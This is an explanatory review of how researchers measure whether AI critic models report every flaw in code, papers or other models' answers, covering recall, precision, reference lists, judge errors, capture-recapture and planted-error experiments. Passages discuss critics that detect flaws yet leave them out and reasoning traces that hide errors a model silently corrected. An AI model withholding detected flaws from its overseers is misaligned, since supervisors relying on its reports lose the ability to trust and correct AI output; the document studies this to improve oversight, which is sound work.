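# How completely AI critics report the flaws they detect

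## What it means for a critic to report every flaw

An AI critic is a language model that points out flaws in a piece of work, such as a program, a scientific paper or another model's answer. Software companies use critics to review code, and AI developers use them to help people grade the output of other models. It is fairly easy to check whether a critic's complaints are true, but harder to check whether it left any out, because the missing complaints don't appear in what it wrote.

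In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, two human-written Python functions for encrypting and decrypting a string. The functions have at least three flaws. The encrypting function passes the text to the encryption library without converting it to bytes, so in Python 3 it crashes on any ordinary string. It also discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. The decrypting function returns raw bytes, although the task asked for a string. CriticGPT reported the discarded tag but not the crash or the raw bytes. It also criticised the name under which the program imports the library, and the researchers note that at least one of its comments describes a bug that does not exist.

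The critique alone doesn't show whether CriticGPT noticed these flaws. CriticGPT can identify one of them, since it objected when another person's solution to the same task returned the decrypted message without decoding it, but it may have overlooked that flaw here.

The text a critic writes is a critique, and each separate complaint in it is a finding. To score a critique, researchers compare it with a reference list of the flaws they know or assume the work contains. Recall is the share of flaws on that list that the critique reports. Precision is the share of findings that are real flaws. With the three flaws above as the reference list, CriticGPT's recall is 1/3, and its precision is 1/2 if the import complaint is the imaginary one.

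A critique can do well on one of these and badly on the other. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of the same buggy program: one describes a serious bug correctly and adds a false claim, while the other offers two minor quibbles. If both quibbles are true, the quibbling critique has perfect precision and is close to useless. (A finding that is true but too small to matter to the reader is a nitpick.)

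Recall also counts every flaw on the list equally, so a critic that misses the trivial half scores the same as one that misses the dangerous half. Severity is how much harm a flaw does, and salience is how readily it draws notice. They often differ, as when a misspelt heading is obvious but harmless, while a reversed sign deep in a calculation is nearly invisible but ruins the result. McAleese and colleagues used one set of bugs that human raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, and another that contractors had inserted deliberately and tested against a critic to make sure they were subtle. The inserted bugs were harder to catch and also more severe. Some of that difference comes from how the team built the sets, since bugs that people have already caught are necessarily catchable. The same selection affects any test of a critic that uses only flaws people have noticed.

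### Why supervisors need complete critiques

Developers train chatbots partly by having people score answers and then training the model towards answers that score well. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and on long or technical work they often can't. Critics are one proposed remedy, because a person who could not have found a bug may still be able to confirm it once a critic has pointed to the line.

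There is decent evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people who read model-written critiques of a summary identified about 50% more flaws than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues later ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

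People now rely on critics when there is too much work to check, as well as when the work is hard to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI code reviewer that by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. They built it because AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check, and they warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

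Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false findings. A false finding wastes the reader's time, but the reader can check the line and reject the complaint, whereas a missing finding gives them nothing to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found the same asymmetry in a related task, where language models write and review answer keys. When the researchers planted errors in the keys, models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Answer keys differ from critiques, but readers have to trust both lists to be complete.

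Incomplete critiques also make poor training material. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human-written critiques of video captions, then repeated the training after deleting one necessary correction from each critique. The model's accuracy at picking the better of two captions fell from 89.8% to 56.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Completeness isn't the only thing that matters, since training on critiques with false corrections lowered accuracy further, to 47.1%.

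### Three ways for a flaw to go missing

A critic may leave a flaw out of its report because it never detected it. It may also have detected the flaw but judged it too minor or too doubtful to mention, or left it out for another reason, such as being asked about something else.

Radiology has had a version of this scheme for decades. Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest x-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the misses by whether the radiologists had looked at the nodule and for how long. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the radiologists never looked at the nodule in about 30% of misses. In about 25% they looked for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45% they looked for longer but did not report it, which the researchers counted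 as a wrong decision. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, an eye-tracking study of people checking aircraft engine blades, applies the same categories to missed defects and suggests low salience as one cause of the recognition failures.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to language models, and they are uncertain even for radiologists. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in searches with several targets, notes that a single time limit may misclassify cases because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. An expert can still look straight at a problem for a good while and leave it out of the report, and that observation does carry over to language models.

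Critics are sometimes deliberately designed to leave out flaws that seem too minor or too doubtful. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in their code reviewer because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They could also adjust the reviewer's threshold for reporting by changing its instructions, from asking for only the most critical and certain problems to asking for as many findings as possible.

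When a critic omits a flaw for other reasons, the request is often the cause. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that models asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule often left out a life-threatening second finding that the same models reported when asked for everything significant. A cap on length can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) scores AI reviewers on errors planted in papers, and two of the systems print only their five to ten highest-ranked comments. A planted error missing from their output may have been detected but ranked too low to print. Such an omission belongs partly to each category, because the cap forces it and a judgement of importance determines which comments are cut.

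A new instruction can get a critic to report a flaw that it detected but left out because nobody asked, though the instruction may not help if the critic never detected the flaw.

### Recall as detection times reporting

Detection means evidence, from any measure, that the model has registered a flaw, whether or not it writes the flaw down. The detection rate is the share of flaws on the reference list that the model detects, and the reporting rate is the share of detected flaws that appear in the critique. If every reported flaw is also a detected one, then

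recall = detection rate × reporting rate

Recall is the detection rate multiplied by the reporting rate, because the number of detected flaws cancels out. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and a model detects 8 and reports 5 of those. The detection rate is 8/10 = 0.8, the reporting rate is 5/8 = 0.625, and recall is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

Now suppose a second model recognises only 5 of the 10 flaws and reports all 5, so its recall is also 0.5. A recall of 0.5 is possible at any detection rate from 0.5 to 1, with the reporting rate falling from 1 to 0.5 as the detection rate rises. Low recall alone therefore can't show that a critic withholds flaws it detected, and we need to measure detection separately.

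The condition about subsets matters too, because a separate measure of detection can miss flaws that the critique names. McAleese and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a person had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Anyone using that classifier to define detection would find critics reporting flaws that they had supposedly not detected. The full formula therefore needs another term:

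recall = (detection rate × reporting rate) + (share undetected × share of those reported anyway)

In the earlier example, the model recognises 8 of 10 flaws and reports 5. If one of those 5 is not among the 8 it recognises, recall is still 0.5, but the reporting rate is now 4/8, or 0.5. Dividing recall by the detection rate would give 0.625 instead.

### What counts as detected

Different measures of detection can give different answers about the same model and the same flaw.

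The simplest test of whether a model has detected a flaw is to ask it for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole piece of work. Saunders and colleagues compared such verdicts with written critiques to measure the discriminator-critique gap, the amount by which a model's ability to tell good work from bad exceeds its ability to say what is wrong. But a model can reach a correct verdict without finding a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of a careless author and mark the answer down for that. It might also blame the wrong thing. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, asked ten models whether pieces of real software contained a security hole, and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. In their opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calls a function vulnerable, but blames a harmless line and praises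 the faulty one as good practice. A scorer who looked only at the verdict would credit it with detecting the flaw.

A direct question about one item is more specific than a request for a full list, and models can answer it more accurately. Chen and colleagues showed models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either asked about each word in turn or asked for all the words that fit. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 on the separate questions and 0.67 on the list, on a scale that combines precision and recall. The model was worse at producing a complete list in one pass than at judging the items one by one, and it had nothing to gain by hiding a word. A critic could show the same gap for the same reason. With reasoning switched on, the model scored 0.98 on both. Reasoning helped much less reliably when the models had to write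 software tests, where no simple rule generates the full set. The flaws in an essay or a proof look more like that case.

A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before it answers, may not reveal every flaw that the model noticed but left out of its report. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of small open models. On school-level maths problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the slip in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the trace. In those cases the model probably caught the error, even though the trace suggests that it missed it.

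Phan and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. It separated these recoveries from ordinary runs almost perfectly. Every recovery run contained an error, so the probe might have been detecting the corrupted text rather than the recovery, though the researchers also report that recovered and unrecovered runs differ inside the model. More importantly, the effect mostly vanished on the models' own mistakes. By the paper's figures, when the smallest R1 model's reasoning went wrong without a planted error, its final answer was right only about one time in nine, so planted errors may make hidden detection look more common than it is.

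### Why the tests need flawless work

Asking a model about a particular flaw, with a question such as "does this function check the authentication tag?", shows it where to look and suggests that something is wrong there. A model that answers yes to "is this a flaw?" might therefore be agreeing with the questioner rather than recognizing the flaw.

Asking a critic the same question about work without the flaw shows whether it detected the flaw or would have reported one anyway. Lu and colleagues paired each vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version, and asked both an open question and one that named the type of weakness. Chen and colleagues took the rate at which models caught errors in flawed answer keys and subtracted the rate of false alarms on correct ones. For keys built from a simple rule, the difference was 0.30 for wrong inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, but the omission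 figure was too close to zero to be sure of. For keys of synonyms, the omission figure was −0.27, meaning that the models claimed something was missing more often when nothing was missing than when something was.

False alarms like these are common, and their frequency depends on how the request is worded. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed models correct programs and asked whether the programs met the requirements. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of one set when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and offer a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2% with the first request to 36.0% with the last. These are older models, and the rates for current ones may well be lower.

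Errors of this size can make a critic seem to withhold flaws when it has reported every one it found. Suppose the model that says yes to 8 flaws out of 10 and reports 5 also says yes to 6 flawless items out of 10. If it guesses yes equally often on flaws it hasn't recognised, it recognises only 5 of the 10 and guesses yes on 3 of the other 5. Counting only the recognised flaws raises its reporting rate from 0.625 to 1.

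## Scoring a critique against a list of known flaws

Recall is only as informative as the reference list. If the list contains only half the flaws in a program, a critic can score a recall of 1 by reporting everything on it and still miss the other half. Researchers build these lists in five main ways: they plant flaws, ask experts, wait for later corrections, use tasks whose errors software can check, or pool the findings of many critics.

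### Where the list comes from

When researchers plant flaws, they know in advance what each flaw is and where it is. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work in Korean (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and recorded every error's location, severity and correct version. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes similar changes to research manuscripts. In one example, the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5×, while the results still give 2.25×.

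A list of planted flaws omits any flaws the work already had. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Song's 30 pieces and presumably made some mistakes that aren't on the list. Planted flaws may also be unlike natural ones. An altered number contradicts another number in the same paper, so a careful reader can find it by comparing the two. A badly conceived experiment may not contradict anything else in the text.

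Experts' lists of natural flaws are incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined a list of 136 issues that experts had identified in 50 proposed code changes. Each time people reviewed the same changes again, they found real issues that the previous round had missed, and there was no sign that they were close to finding them all. The list also omitted 41 concerns that were each raised by at least three independent families of AI reviewers. Many of the most common of these turned out to be genuine bugs.

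The experts' list also has entries that probably don't belong. Of the six issues that none of the 20 tools caught, four were minor complaints about style. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable, including an objection to a method that the programmer had left unfinished on purpose. A critic that rightly doesn't flag that method gets a lower recall score.

Later corrections can supply a list of known flaws, but the list omits any that nobody has noticed or fixed. For *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues took copies of 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, then collected 2,457 bugs in them that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The researchers estimate from the rate of repairs that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within ten years. The list also contains errors. Language models extracted the bugs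 from the projects' histories, and the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand. A correction or retraction notice for a scientific paper can similarly confirm one serious flaw, but it doesn't show how many others the paper has.

Zhang and colleagues also use a much quicker kind of correction, the changes that developers make after an AI reviewer has commented on their code. The reviewer influences its own reference list, because a bug it points out is more likely to get fixed, and so to enter the list, than one that neither it nor the developer noticed. This probably makes measured recall higher than true recall.

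When a program can check the work, a failed test proves that there is at least one flaw, without relying on anyone's opinion. It doesn't show how many flaws there are, and a passed test doesn't prove there are none. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI reviewer read 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests and flagged 20 of them. The researchers ran each flagged program and a reference solution on the inputs mentioned in the findings. The outputs differed in two cases, on inputs the tests had never tried, and matched in nine. The other nine findings yielded no valid input. Two out of 20 is too few to conclude much from, and a disagreement with the reference solution doesn't prove that the program broke its specification.

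Pooling many critics' findings gives a longer list than any one critic would, provided somebody checks them. But the pool can't contain a flaw that every critic missed, and critics miss many of the same things. Paina and colleagues found that, even within a single type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Recall measured against a pooled list will therefore tend to be too high for the critics that contributed to it.

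### Splitting a critique and matching its findings

Critiques often come as running prose, so a scorer has to decide what counts as one finding. "The function never closes the file, so a busy server will run out of file handles and crash" could count as one finding or three.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, deal with this by scoring something smaller than a finding. Their method, MetaCritique, breaks a critique into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. GPT-4 does the splitting, and it also writes a reference answer and a reference critique for comparison. It then makes a yes-or-no judgement about each unit:

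precision = true units in the critique ÷ all units in the critique

recall = reference units that the critique states or implies ÷ all units in the reference critique

MetaCritique's precision counts a true complaint as true even if GPT-4's reference critique doesn't include it. Its recall, however, measures how much of that reference critique the critic being scored reproduced. Sun and colleagues had people rate the reference critiques, which averaged 6.56 on a seven-point scale, but a good critique can still leave out flaws.

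Counting units also gives more weight to flaws that take longer to explain. Suppose the reference critique spends five units on one flaw and two on another. A critique that covers only the first flaw gets a recall of 5/7, or 0.71, although it names only half the flaws. This method tends to lower the recall of brief critics. The human-written critiques in the study averaged 3.3 units, compared with 8.1 for model-written critiques and 7.0 for the references. In the final ranking, the human critiques had the highest precision (83%), but their recall (61%) was lower than that of AUTO-J, a small open critic model (71%). This may be partly because people wrote less about each flaw, rather than because they overlooked more flaws.

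Counting whole flaws instead requires matching each finding to an entry on the list. Song did this with a points system. A finding got three points for citing the same line as a planted error, up to four for sharing its keywords, and one for giving the same error type. Two points were enough for a match, so a finding that cited the right line counted even if it described a different problem. The system may also have missed some real matches, because the keywords were mostly Korean and 20 of one reviewer's 30 critiques in one run were in English.

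A judge model can compare meanings, but it needs a clear test for what counts as the same flaw. Paina and colleagues had theirs check whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. The judge found 97.6% of the 67 matches that experts had confirmed, and 98.8% of the matches it declared were right. Zhang and colleagues used a looser rule that gave full credit to comments that caught only part of a problem, and experts agreed with their judge on 85.6% of decisions. GPT-4's recall judgements in MetaCritique were right about 86% of the time, roughly as often as another person's on the same task.

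Judge errors don't simply add noise. Let *r* be the critic's true recall, *s* the chance that the judge recognises a flaw the critique does report, and *f* the chance that it gives credit for a flaw the critique doesn't report. Then

measured recall = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a critic with a true recall of 0.3 scores 0.34, and one with a true recall of 0.9 scores 0.82, so the judge overstates the weak critic's recall and understates the strong one's. Long critiques may also have an advantage, because each finding is another chance for a false match. Song's rule that each finding can match only one error limits this advantage. Without the rule, a vague complaint about "poor error handling" could earn credit for several flaws.

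### Severity, F-scores and length

Plain recall ignores severity, so a scorer can give serious flaws more weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the reported flaws divided by the total weight of the list. For example, if a list has two dangerous flaws and eight trivial ones, a critic that reports only six trivial flaws has a plain recall of 0.6, and a critic that reports only the two dangerous ones has 0.2. If a dangerous flaw weighs five times as much as a trivial one, their scores become 6/18 = 0.33 and 10/18 = 0.56. The ranking flips at a weight of three, and the scorer can't determine from the data whether the right weight is two or ten.

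Reporting recall separately for each level of severity is safer. Zhang and colleagues did so, using the developers' later changes as the list of known flaws, and found that the tools' recall was hardly better for critical issues (37.7%) than for low-severity ones (35.4%). However, a language model assigned the severity labels, and recall on low-severity issues is harder to interpret because developers often ignore trivial complaints.

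Many studies combine precision *P* and recall *R* into an F-score:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (β² × *P* + *R*)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and with a higher β, recall counts for more. A critic with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4 gets the same F<sub>1</sub>, 0.55, as a critic with those numbers swapped. With β = 2, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.72. F<sub>1</sub> is a poor guide to whether a critic reports everything, because a cautious critic can offset its omissions with high precision. Among the 15 tools that Zhang and colleagues plotted, CodeRabbit had the highest recall and the second-lowest precision, while Graphite had the second-highest precision and the second-lowest recall.

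Recall also depends on how much a critic writes. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and imaginary bugs. Across the models in *PROBE*, the number of findings had a correlation of 0.94 with recall. To compare critics fairly, a scorer can apply the same limit to each, such as counting only its five highest-ranked findings. If each finding covers one flaw, that limit caps recall on a list of 14 flaws at 5/14, or 0.36.

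### When the list is incomplete

Suppose a critic writes 12 findings about a program, and the reference list has 10 flaws. Six findings match the list, four describe real flaws missing from it, and two are false. A scorer who treats every unmatched finding as false gets a precision of 6/12 = 0.50, but the true figure is 10/12 = 0.83. If someone checks the unmatched findings and adds the four real flaws to the list, the list then has 14 flaws, and recall rises from 6/10 = 0.60 to 10/14 = 0.71.

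The new recall figure is too high, because every flaw added to the list is one that this critic found. If another critic then finds six more real flaws that the first one missed, the list grows to 20 and the first critic's recall drops to 10/20 = 0.50. Precision doesn't have this problem, because whether a finding is true doesn't depend on the program's other flaws.

*PROBE* shows how large the error in precision can get. None of the ten models tested had a measured precision above 8.1%. Paina and colleagues then gave samples of the findings to a panel of AI judges, which were told to demonstrate each bug on a real input. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that had matched nothing on the list. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. They estimate that a perfect bug finder, one that reported exactly the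 bugs people would fix within five to ten years, would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

Maintainers may not want to read all those findings, though. By the same estimates, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the models reported would still be unfixed after ten years at the current pace. Some of them may be nitpicks, so a critic's true precision depends partly on whether valid but unimportant findings count.

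*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, does not report precision, because its reference list comes from known repairs and a comment outside the list may still be right. Song counted such comments as false positives, so Song's precision figures, between 21% and 35%, may well be too low.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Error seeding uses planted flaws to estimate the number of natural ones. Suppose a document contains 20 planted flaws, and a critic finds 10 of them along with 15 natural flaws. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the critic has found about half of them too, so the document has about 30 natural flaws. If the planted flaws are harder to find, which is what CriticGPT's contractors aimed for, the estimate will be too high.

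Capture-recapture does without planting and uses the overlap between two critics. The method comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch and tag *n*₁ animals, release them, later catch *n*₂ animals, and count the number *m* that already have tags. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, if every animal is equally easy to catch, the tagged share of the second catch should be about the same as the share of the whole population caught the first time. So *m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*, and

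*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Software engineers adopted the method in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They wanted to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed so they could decide whether to inspect the document again. If one inspector finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different faults, so about five should remain.

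Some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and a critic finds each of 50 salient ones with probability 0.9 and each of 50 obscure ones with probability 0.1. Two critics working independently each find, on average, 45 salient flaws and 5 obscure ones, or 50 in all. They both find 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 of the salient flaws and 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 of the obscure ones, an overlap of 41. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61. The critics have found 59 different flaws between them, so only about two seem to remain, when there are actually 41.

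The overlap is large because both critics found the easy flaws, and the formula interprets a large overlap as a sign that the search is nearly complete. (Two critics with different specialities would produce the opposite error, a small overlap and an estimate that is too high.)

Song's data can be used to check the formula, because the number of planted errors is known to be 150. In one run, a fresh session of the model that had written the work matched 56 of them, GPT-5.4 matched 64, and 35 were matched by both. The formula gives 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors in total. Together the two reviewers found 85 different errors, so the estimate implies that they missed about 17, but they actually missed 65.

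Software inspectors run into the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, conclude that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

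Some versions allow for flaws that differ in difficulty. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, recommend two of them but warn that capture-recapture estimates are occasionally wildly wrong. One is Chao's estimator, which in its simplest form adds *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂ to the number of flaws found so far, where *f*₁ is the number that exactly one critic found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. For the 100 flaws above, it gives about 63 with two critics, 70 with three and 90 with four. It therefore helps only when there are several critics, and they still have to be independent.

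### Whether more passes can make up for low recall

In a 2022 discussion of his post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, argued that precision matters much more than recall because "you can compensate bad recall with compute". He was talking about people who judge AI-written proposals for making AI safe, where recall is the share of good proposals that the judges accept. If they reject nine good proposals out of ten, an AI system can write ten times as many, and one good proposal may be all they need.

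The remark doesn't apply to running a critic several times and combining the findings, because the aim here is to find all the flaws in one piece of work, and finding more easy flaws doesn't make up for missing a hard one. If a single pass finds a flaw with probability *p*, and the passes are independent, then *k* passes find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table compares a program in which every flaw has *p* = 0.5 with the earlier mixture of salient and obscure flaws. One pass gives the same recall on both.

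| Passes | Expected recall, every flaw at 0.5 | Expected recall, half at 0.9 and half at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.826 |

With the mixture, the critic needs 14 passes to reach the recall that three passes give when all the flaws are equally easy. If a single pass has a 0.01 probability of finding each obscure flaw, instead of 0.1, the critic needs 138. If it can't detect the obscure flaws at all, recall never rises above one half. Leike's remark therefore applies to critics only for flaws that a single pass has a reasonable chance of finding.

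Real critics gain some recall from extra compute, but the cost rises quickly. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting they tried to the highest, recall about tripled, from 5.3% to 17.3%, while the cost rose about sixteenfold, from $8 to $131. Zhang and colleagues ran one reviewing system with three combinations of models, at costs from $87 to $491. Each combination found exactly 48 of the listed issues, though not the same 48.

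Repeating a review with the same model helped little in Song's experiment. The best single review by the model that had written the work matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and two reviews by that model matched 64. Replacing one of the two with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85. A different model may have a better chance of finding flaws that the first has trouble detecting, and more reviews by the first model can't improve that chance. But GPT-5.4 may also just be the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

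Each extra pass takes more compute and can also add false findings. The people the critic was supposed to help then have to sort through them.

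## Experiments that plant errors in scientific papers

Medical journals were testing their human reviewers with planted errors by the 1990s. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, describes a trial in which researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they commented on. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports that nobody spotted more than five of the errors and 16% of the reviewers didn't spot any.

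A larger trial had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) recruited 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and sent them three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, a recall of 29% to 33%. Individual reviewers varied a lot; *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on one of the papers. Training some of the reviewers between papers helped only slightly.

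The error reviewers reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers who didn't reject the paper also reported fewer errors overall.

These figures count what the reviewers wrote down, which may be less than they noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ*'s reviewers recalled telling the journal that its test paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three of them and offering more comprehensive feedback on request. The paper had eight planted errors, so this reviewer's recall was at most 3/8, however many they had noticed. A reviewer who is advising an editor on whether to publish has little reason to keep listing flaws once the answer is clear. It's hard to know how many reviewers stopped early, though, and in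 Schroter and colleagues' trial, reviewers who rejected the paper reported more errors than those who didn't.

### Choosing the errors

Researchers can run an AI critic on hundreds of papers and ask it to report every flaw it finds. In three recent experiments, researchers planted errors in papers, choosing them in quite different ways.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) drew up 62 categories of error for experimental psychology, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and used them to plant ten errors in each of ten papers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, which was too easy, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis required, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Litvak only spot-checked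 the planted errors, so a few of the 100 may be invalid.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated the whole process. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a language model list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held but the text stayed coherent. They used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and each filtered its own errors. It first removed any that were invalid or looked too easy. Then a fresh copy of the model, told that the altered paper contained a broken claim, read the paper and tried to find the error. The researchers discarded any error it found.

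Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's survived. Xi and colleagues discarded papers that wouldn't compile and kept one error in each remaining paper, which left 713 altered papers. Human annotators checked 58 of the errors and accepted 57.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* uses 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and sorts its 3,365 planted errors into four categories. Surface errors are small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. Claim errors are false statements, such as a theorem stated without a condition it needs. Reasoning errors break a proof, for example by leaving out a case. Experimental errors are mistakes in handling or interpreting data, such as treating a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence.

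One language model wrote these errors, and another kept only those that conflicted with something else in the paper or were clear mistakes in method. One of the researchers then checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be unclear.

### The number of comments

The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. GPT-5.5 also wrote more findings across the ten papers, 512 compared with Reviewer3's 125. Ranking all 11 systems by number of findings gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the top two are swapped.

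Reviewer3 caught the most planted errors per finding, about one for every four, while GPT-5.5 caught one for every seven. These ratios don't measure precision, because Litvak didn't check the other findings.

GPT-5.5's 71% is much higher than the medical reviewers' 25% to 33%, but the papers, the errors and the task were all different. GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments on each paper. Few human reviewers would write that many, even if they had noticed 51 problems.

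Xi and colleagues let each model return up to ten excerpts from a paper, ranked by importance, and capped the excerpts' length so that a model couldn't succeed by quoting everything. They scored an error as found at *k* if at least one of the first *k* excerpts matched a passage that the error affected. Since each paper has one planted error, the score is the recall that a critic would get if it could report only *k* findings.

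| Model | Recall at *k* = 1 | Recall at *k* = 3 | Recall at *k* = 10 | Average number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

With three guesses, the models score fairly close together. With ten, GPT-5 and DeepSeek score well above the other three, largely because those three usually stopped after about four or five excerpts. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model stops early when it can't detect any more errors. It might also stop because it rates the other possible errors it has detected as too unlikely to report. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

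About half of the errors GPT-5 found were fourth or lower in its ranking, so a limit of three findings would have cut its recall by about half.

All these scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues built the test only from errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had already failed to find. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Review pipelines

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compares zero-shot prompting, where a single prompt asks a model to review the whole paper, with pipelines that call a model many times. One pipeline, OpenAIReview, splits the paper into passages and checks each against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. Another, 'coarse, gives different sections to different agents and then edits their comments into one list. The comparison also includes Reviewer3, whose makers don't disclose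 which model it uses. The table gives recall on 24 of the papers, using the best model the researchers tried with each system.

| System | All errors | Experimental | Claim | Reasoning | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Zero-shot GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
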